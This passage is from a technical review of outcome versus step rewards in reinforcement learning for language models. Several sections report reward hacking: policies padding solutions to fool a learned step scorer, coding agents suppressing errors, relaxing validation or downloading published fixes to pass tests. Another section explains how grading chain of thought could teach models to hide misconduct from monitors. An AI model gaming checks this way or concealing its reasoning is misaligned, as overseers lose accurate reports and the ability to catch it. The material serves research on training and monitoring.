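VeriGate gained 3.0 points over GRPO with the smaller model, and 1.6 points in a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, so they depend heavily on tests with low starting scores. On the AMC competition problems, for example, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%, which accounts for more than two-thirds of its total gain in points. On the thirty-problem AIME, the larger model's gain was one problem.

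The variants show where the improvement comes from. Using a single number from the step scorer, only on failed groups, raised the average by 1.9 points. Ding and colleagues likewise found that most of PRPO's benefit did not require separate credit for steps. Crediting each step with only its own score did worse than the single number, and adding later scores did better, as expected if early steps matter mainly for what they make possible. But correcting the outcome-only method's update closed more than half of the gap to VeriGate without any step scores, so a comparison with an ordinary GRPO run overstates the need for step scores.

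The runs share the same starting model, training problems and number of attempts per problem, but the information available to them differs because the outside scorer is more than four times the size of the smaller policy and adds knowledge from its own training. Agrawal and colleagues also compared VeriGate with TreeRPO, which derives its step signals by checking the answers of branching solutions. With a model specialized in mathematics, VeriGate averaged 39.8% on three tests and TreeRPO 37.2%. VeriGate was 0.7 points worse on MATH, and most of its advantage came from the thirty AIME problems.

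### How a policy exploits a learned step scorer

Training only on the product of step scores gave the worst result in the table, an average of 10.0%, far below that of ordinary GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues examined this failure on training problems that the model still failed every time after one pass of GRPO. The step scorer's ratings rose quickly during training, while the share of right answers hardly changed. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. Wrong solutions with high scores tended to be longer and have more steps, and they used certain stylistic words unusually often.

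A second scorer that had no part in training, Math-Shepherd, exposed the difference:

| Training signal | Average rating by the scorer used in training | Average rating by the other scorer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The large gap between the two ratings in the first row indicates that the policy had learned the peculiarities of one scorer. The second row shows less of this. Agrawal and colleagues take the higher rating from Math-Shepherd as a sign of better reasoning, but the share of correct answers is nearly the same, and Math-Shepherd is also an imperfect learned scorer.

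VeriGate's advantages also provably stay the same if every cumulative credit in a group changes from $c$ to $ac+b$, with the same $a>0$ and $b$ for all steps. A habit that raises all credits by the same amount therefore gains no advantage. This does not protect against padding with extra steps. If the scores are probabilities of correctness, they are never negative, so each extra step adds to the credit of all the steps before it. Five steps rated 0.8 give the first step a credit of 4, and twenty such steps give it 16. The gate appears to provide most of the protection, since the same step credits without it reduced average accuracy from 27.8% to 21.7%.

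One weakness of the gate is that it uses the scorer for the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found the scorer least reliable. The scorer's ratings matched correctness reasonably well on MATH, but it gave low ratings to many correct solutions on a harder collection of problems.

These errors affect any comparison between learned step rewards and an exact answer check. If step rewards do worse, the scorer's mistakes may be the cause, and exact step labels might have done better. If step rewards do better, the reason may be the scorer's additional knowledge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that learned step scorers bring back the opportunity for gaming that exact checks had removed from outcome rewards. It proposes checking steps by program instead, against the declared type of each operation. A fair test of how detailed the labels should be would use exact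 checks for both outcome and step labels, or learned scorers for both with equal data, as Lightman and colleagues did for selection.

### Step rewards that did not help

Programmatic step checks do not guarantee success either. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of generated problem. In one, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of statements comparing prices. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. About half the problems of each kind have no valid solution path, and for these the model should say so.

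The experiments included many step rewards, some from another language model acting as judge, some from the model's uncertainty about its next token, and some from a rule that compared intermediate values with the correct ones. They also varied how to divide a solution into steps and how to combine step rewards with the outcome reward. None of the step rewards was effective for any of the three models on either kind of problem. These results appear in a short appendix without numbers, so readers can't tell whether the step rewards did slightly worse than outcome rewards, had no effect, or made training unstable.

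The outcome-only runs show how difficult the price problems were. All three models ended with exactly 50% accuracy because they answered "Unknown" every time, which is correct only for problems without a solution. GRPO produces no gradient once a model always gives the same answer. Accurate labels on intermediate prices could in principle have helped the models stop doing this, since a partly correct chain would have earned more reward than an immediate "Unknown".

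Other remedies did work. Training first on problems with five prices instead of fifteen raised accuracy to 94% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 97% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but left the smallest at 50%. The paper's own method, ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to each group of attempts, and accuracy was then 66% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 99% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 61% for the smallest. A worked solution gives the model much more information than a mark on each step, because it includes actions the model might never have tried.

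The negative result from Liu and colleagues shows that useful step rewards can be hard to design, even where a program can supply the correct intermediate values. This is unexpected given the proof by Motwani and colleagues that a curriculum and dense step rewards have the same benefit, but it does not contradict that proof. Liu and colleagues do not say whether any of their designs met its conditions.

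### What the experiments can say about the theorems

The theorems predict how the number of trajectories grows with the horizon and with coverage. These experiments mostly compare accuracy at one budget and one range of lengths. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of events from one to ten, but reported the effect of the reward weight by task type, not by length. The lengths are also modest if a step is a line of reasoning, so polynomial and exponential growth are hard to tell apart. The human-marked solutions have about six steps in Uesato and colleagues' study and eleven in Lightman and colleagues', and the price problems have five to fourteen.

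Coverage is mostly unmeasured. With success-or-failure labels, it depends on how often the starting model solves each problem. The closest available measurement is the share of MATH problems that Agrawal and colleagues' model failed in all eight attempts. A model with a true success rate of 31% on a problem would still fail all eight attempts 5% of the time, so this result can't reliably distinguish that rate from one in a billion. The theorems' predictions for those two rates differ greatly.

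The goal often changes too, since human step labels reward valid reasoning and answer checks reward correct answers, whereas the sufficiency theorems assume that both labels come from a single reward. The matched experiment by Lightman and colleagues comes closest to this assumption, because the same judge supplied both labels. The more detailed step labels gave an advantage that outcome labels did not match with up to 200 solutions per problem. This could be because outcome labels require polynomially more data, because they require exponentially more, or because of a weakness in how the outcome scorer learns.

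Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's synthetic experiment had exact outcome and step rewards and known starting success rates, but all its responses were the same length. Zhu and colleagues' generated stories would allow a comparison across lengths, because a program can check every intermediate state and the experimenter controls both the chain length and the model's earlier training. One could train on chains of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps with each kind of label and record how many attempts each needs to reach the same accuracy. If outcome labels require more attempts by a factor proportional to $H$, that factor would grow eightfold between the shortest and longest chains. If success requires every step to be right and the starting model gets each one right 90% of the time, the number of attempts per success would grow fortyfold over the same range. At 80% per step, it would grow about 2,500-fold.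 A further series could hold the starting success rate constant as the chains get longer, which would separate the effect of length from that of coverage.

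## What developers report and what long agent tasks show

Developers of large models train on more attempts, and much longer ones, than most of the controlled experiments did. But they seldom compare outcome and per-step labels on the same model, so their reports mainly show which rewards they chose and how well the model performed.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known success of outcome labels, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A first version, R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning with GRPO. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with sixteen answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

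The starting accuracy helps explain why this worked. If a model solves every problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of its groups of sixteen attempts contain at least one success, and the coverage ratio is only about six. The theorems predict that learning from outcome labels requires little extra data under these conditions. R1-Zero is weaker evidence about problems a base model never solves.

DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, either for outcomes or for steps. It had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken computing time and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is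 correct.

These practical objections to obtaining and using step labels don't imply that outcome labels contain as much information. Models can also exploit learned outcome scorers. When DeepSeek later used learned preference models for general requests, it restricted them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek would have had to repeat the R1-Zero run with accurate step labels and the same computing budget to find out what step labels would have added.

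### Where newer models receive their rewards

DeepSeek still scored whole attempts when it trained *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It used GRPO to train separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding. It scored easily checked tasks with rules or test cases. For other tasks, the model itself judged trajectories against written criteria, and DeepSeek also trained this judging ability with reinforcement learning.

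More than ten specialists then taught the final model token by token. In this procedure, called on-policy distillation, the student $\pi_\theta$ writes its own attempts, and training reduces

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\bigr),$$

the weighted divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$. The final model therefore receives a signal at every token, although nobody has labelled a step. The signal comes from models that learned from scores on whole attempts, so outcome labels still had to be sufficient for training the specialists. Xiaomi had already combined specialist training with distillation in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

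*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduced no new training algorithm and attributed essentially all the gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks, with calibrated difficulty. This is the developer's own assessment, but it fits the theory, since a label is most informative when the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, combined checkable rewards with the model's own critique of its outputs in *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes a research agent trained with outcome rewards, where step $i$ of a correct $T$-step attempt received $r\gamma^{T-i}$, with $r$ the outcome reward and $\gamma$ below 1. With $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the first action earns 0.38 in a successful attempt of 20 steps and 0.08 in one of 50. The rewards differ between steps but depend only on position and length, so they encourage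 shorter attempts without identifying the useful actions. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but doesn't specify what each reward applies to.

*GLM-5* (2026) reports combining rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models (language models acting as judges) in the general stage of its reinforcement learning, to offset the weaknesses of each type. It found outcome reward models efficient but more prone to exploitation.

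Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in which each step used sixteen attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, with an average of about 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt. In agentic coding tasks, the basic label was whether the final code passed its tests, and every token in an attempt started with the same advantage. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7. One pass/fail bit per 100,000 tokens is extremely sparse by Ord's measure, but both models already scored around half on this benchmark before reinforcement learning began. Xiaomi also discarded groups in which every attempt failed, so the models learned nothing from tasks they never solved.

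Xiaomi enriched the test results without labelling each step. For a subset of tasks with high pass rates, a grading agent scored the quality of the solution and of the work that led to it, and the reward became

$$R=R_{test}\cdot S_{sol}\cdot S_{beh}.$$

For the remaining agentic coding tasks, the grader compared all the attempts in a group and moved credit from the weaker passing solutions to the better ones. When two of four attempts pass, for example, each passing attempt starts with an advantage of $+0.5$. If the grader gives one of them half the weight of the other, their advantages become $+0.33$ and $+0.67$, and the failures stay at $-0.5$.

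An experiment on coding tasks alone suggests that the grader's comparisons helped. Without the grader, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. With the grader, the pass rate kept improving through training step 52. Audits also found that models trained without the grader increasingly relied on workarounds such as suppressing errors or relaxing validation. Better labels on whole attempts therefore improved training without separate credit for steps, much as a better judge of whole solutions improved Lightman and colleagues' scorers. In the full run, grading accounted for 12.7% of the $2.6 million spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model.

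Xiaomi did add finer-grained credit for formatting violations and faulty tool calls, because a successful outcome can reinforce these errors. In a successful attempt, the flagged tokens receive no credit. In a failed one, they receive a larger penalty and the other tokens a smaller one, so the total penalty stays the same. For example, if 100 of 1,000 tokens are flagged in a failed attempt with an advantage of $-0.5$ and a penalty multiplier of 2, the flagged tokens get $-1$ and the others about $-0.44$. These rules can detect malformed commands, but not well-formed commands that were bad choices.

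*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) went further with a much smaller model, scoring each turn (one action by the model and the environment's response) for the accuracy of its tool calls and the useful information it gained. Training reduced recurrent errors and raised task scores. But the results come from a single model trained on both turn scores and outcome rewards, so they don't separate the effects of the two.

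| Model | Where the developer attached rewards |
|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, reasoning tasks | Whole response |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Whole attempt, followed by token-level distillation |
| Kimi-Researcher, by Moonshot AI | Whole attempt, reduced for earlier steps by a fixed factor |
| *GLM-5*, general stage | Finished response |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Whole attempt, with adjustments for faulty segments |
| *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, agent tasks | Whole attempt and single turns |

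The table is a selective sample. Developers are more likely to publish methods that worked, though DeepSeek's account of its abandoned attempts is an exception. Closed laboratories rarely disclose their rewards, so the choices of a few open developers may not represent the field.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers may also avoid step rewards on reasoning because a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, can reveal misconduct that does not show in the final result. Xiaomi found coding agents that passed tests by copying published fixes. One model, assigned to repair a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, wrote, "Let me just look at the file directly from the GitHub raw URL", and then downloaded the corrected file.

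If a step scorer penalized that sentence, the model could avoid the penalty either by not downloading the file or by downloading it without writing the sentence. The second option would keep the outcome reward as long as the copied fix still passed the tests, so training could make the reasoning look better without changing the behaviour.

OpenAI says in *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* that it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitors can still detect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, such as deception. It reports that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

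OpenAI did not fully keep to this practice. It found that some rewards had accidentally depended on the chain of thought in models it had already released. It corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that the error had made the models' reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment written after discussions with OpenAI staff, mostly agrees with the analysis. But the accident was limited, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer deliberately scored every line of reasoning throughout training.

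The restriction is on what a grader reads, so it can apply to outcome labels too. If a grader gives an attempt zero reward because the reasoning mentions a leaked answer, the model again has an incentive not to mention it. Step rewards on reasoning are harder to reconcile with the restriction because the steps are the text the grader must not see. A developer can still reward tool calls and other visible actions. They can also score a step by sampling completions from it, as long as a program checks only the final answers and nobody trains a process reward model to read the reasoning.

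Other developers make different choices about which parts of the output to score. *DeepSeek-R1* used a reward for the share of reasoning written in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also included the reasoning when scoring safety, but scored helpfulness only on the final summary.

### Credit for single turns

Some of DeepSeek's objections to step labels are weaker for agents that use tools. Each turn is a natural step, and the environment's response gives a judge some evidence of whether the action worked. The same state, such as a room or web page, can also recur, which lets a learner compare different actions taken from it.

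Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), uses such repeated states to extend GRPO. *SIRI* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage of an action $a_t$ in state $s$:

$$A(a_t)=\frac{R(\tau)-\mu_{\mathcal G}}{\sigma_{\mathcal G}}+\omega\,\frac{R_t-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},\qquad R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{H}\gamma^{k-t}r_k .$$

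The first term compares whole attempts, as in GRPO. The second compares $R_t$, the discounted reward that followed the action, with the rewards that followed other actions taken in the same state. The symbols $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within each group, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the second comparison.

Suppose an agent tries sixteen times to find a key and open a door. It finds the key in four attempts and opens the door in three of those. Ignoring the discount, GRPO gives $-0.48$ to the attempt in which the agent found the key but didn't open the door, the same as to the twelve in which it never found the key. When GiGPO compares the four attempts from the point where the agent holds the key, the failed attempt's next action gets $-1.73$, because the other three succeeded from there. GiGPO can therefore locate the mistake more precisely, but in the failed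 attempt it still gives no positive credit to the action that found the key, since no reward followed.

GiGPO needs no extra attempts from each state, as *State2State* (2026) notes, so it takes much less compute than scoring steps by sampling completions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that GiGPO outperformed matched GRPO runs on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The survey adds that these gains don't show what each step contributed or that the method works in other environments.

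GiGPO's step credit also comes entirely from outcomes. *Every Step Counts* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, criticizes GiGPO for not evaluating the intermediate steps themselves. *My FAULT* (2026) points out that when every attempt fails, all future rewards are zero, so the step credit disappears too. That paper instead derives step credit from the model's diagnoses of its own errors, but keeps the final reward as the trusted signal by verifying and weighting those diagnoses according to outcomes.

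A different approach is to have a learned judge score each turn. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) gives a turn the reward

$$o+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}r_i,$$

where $o$ is the outcome of the attempt and $r_1,\dots,r_m$ are separate judgements of the turn, based on the action and what happened next. If both kinds of score run from 0 to 1, a fully approved turn in a failed attempt earns as much as a fully rejected turn in a successful one. The paper argues that outcome-only rewards leave most turns without supervision. That overstates the problem, because GRPO passes the outcome on to every turn, whether useful or harmful.

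*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) compares outcome and process rewards for agents that analyse data. With process rewards, accuracy was 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench. Both scores were higher than with outcome rewards alone. The outcome-only run stopped improving after 200 steps, by which time its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, had fallen to about 0.12. With process rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose with process rewards but not with outcome rewards alone.

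Given the loss of variety, the process rewards may have produced this gain either by supplying information that the outcomes lacked or by keeping the model exploring. Xiaomi controls entropy in its own training by adjusting the limits on each update, which requires no step labels. Comparing the process-reward run with an outcome-only run that has similar entropy control would help separate the two effects.

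Some failures also can't be traced to a single turn. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to judge finished attempts, rewards only the final verdict, and then tests whether they can locate the first error. On agent tasks, this training raised accuracy at locating errors by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for three models. The gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics, which the paper attributes to failures caused by missing actions, insufficient evidence or unproductive exploration. For example, an agent may fail because it never checked a customer's address, even though every action it took was valid.

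Reported gains also need replication. *RLVP* (2026) describes most learned dense rewards as fragile under optimization and cites work in which results varied widely between random seeds or failed to replicate. It favours process checks that a program can verify.

### Whether the gain grows with task length

The policy-gradient calculation for the additive chain suggests that accurate step labels should become more valuable as tasks get longer, because the noise from other steps grows. This does not extend to GiGPO's step credit, which adds nothing in the chain at any length when the only reward comes at the end. Every attempt passes through the same states, one per step, so each state's group contains the same attempts as the whole group, ranked the same way. The discount scales all their rewards equally, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that scaling, so GiGPO's two terms are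 identical.

GiGPO's advantage depends on attempts that diverge and later reach the same state. If each choice between two actions led to a new state, sixteen attempts could be in sixteen different states after four steps, with no shared state at which to compare their actions. An agent in a small house may keep returning to the same rooms however long the task lasts, but an agent editing a large program may never reach the same state twice, especially if the state includes everything it has written.

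The agent comparisons cannot settle the question, because household tasks, online shopping and data analysis differ in far more than length. A larger gain on one of them would not show the effect of additional turns. An experiment like the one outlined for Zhu and colleagues' stories could measure that effect if it varied the number of turns within a single agent environment. The developers' reports cannot settle the question either, because Xiaomi trained on attempts of more than 100,000 tokens but relied mainly on labels for whole attempts, and the Nanbeige team scored individual turns only on relatively easy tasks with short trajectories.
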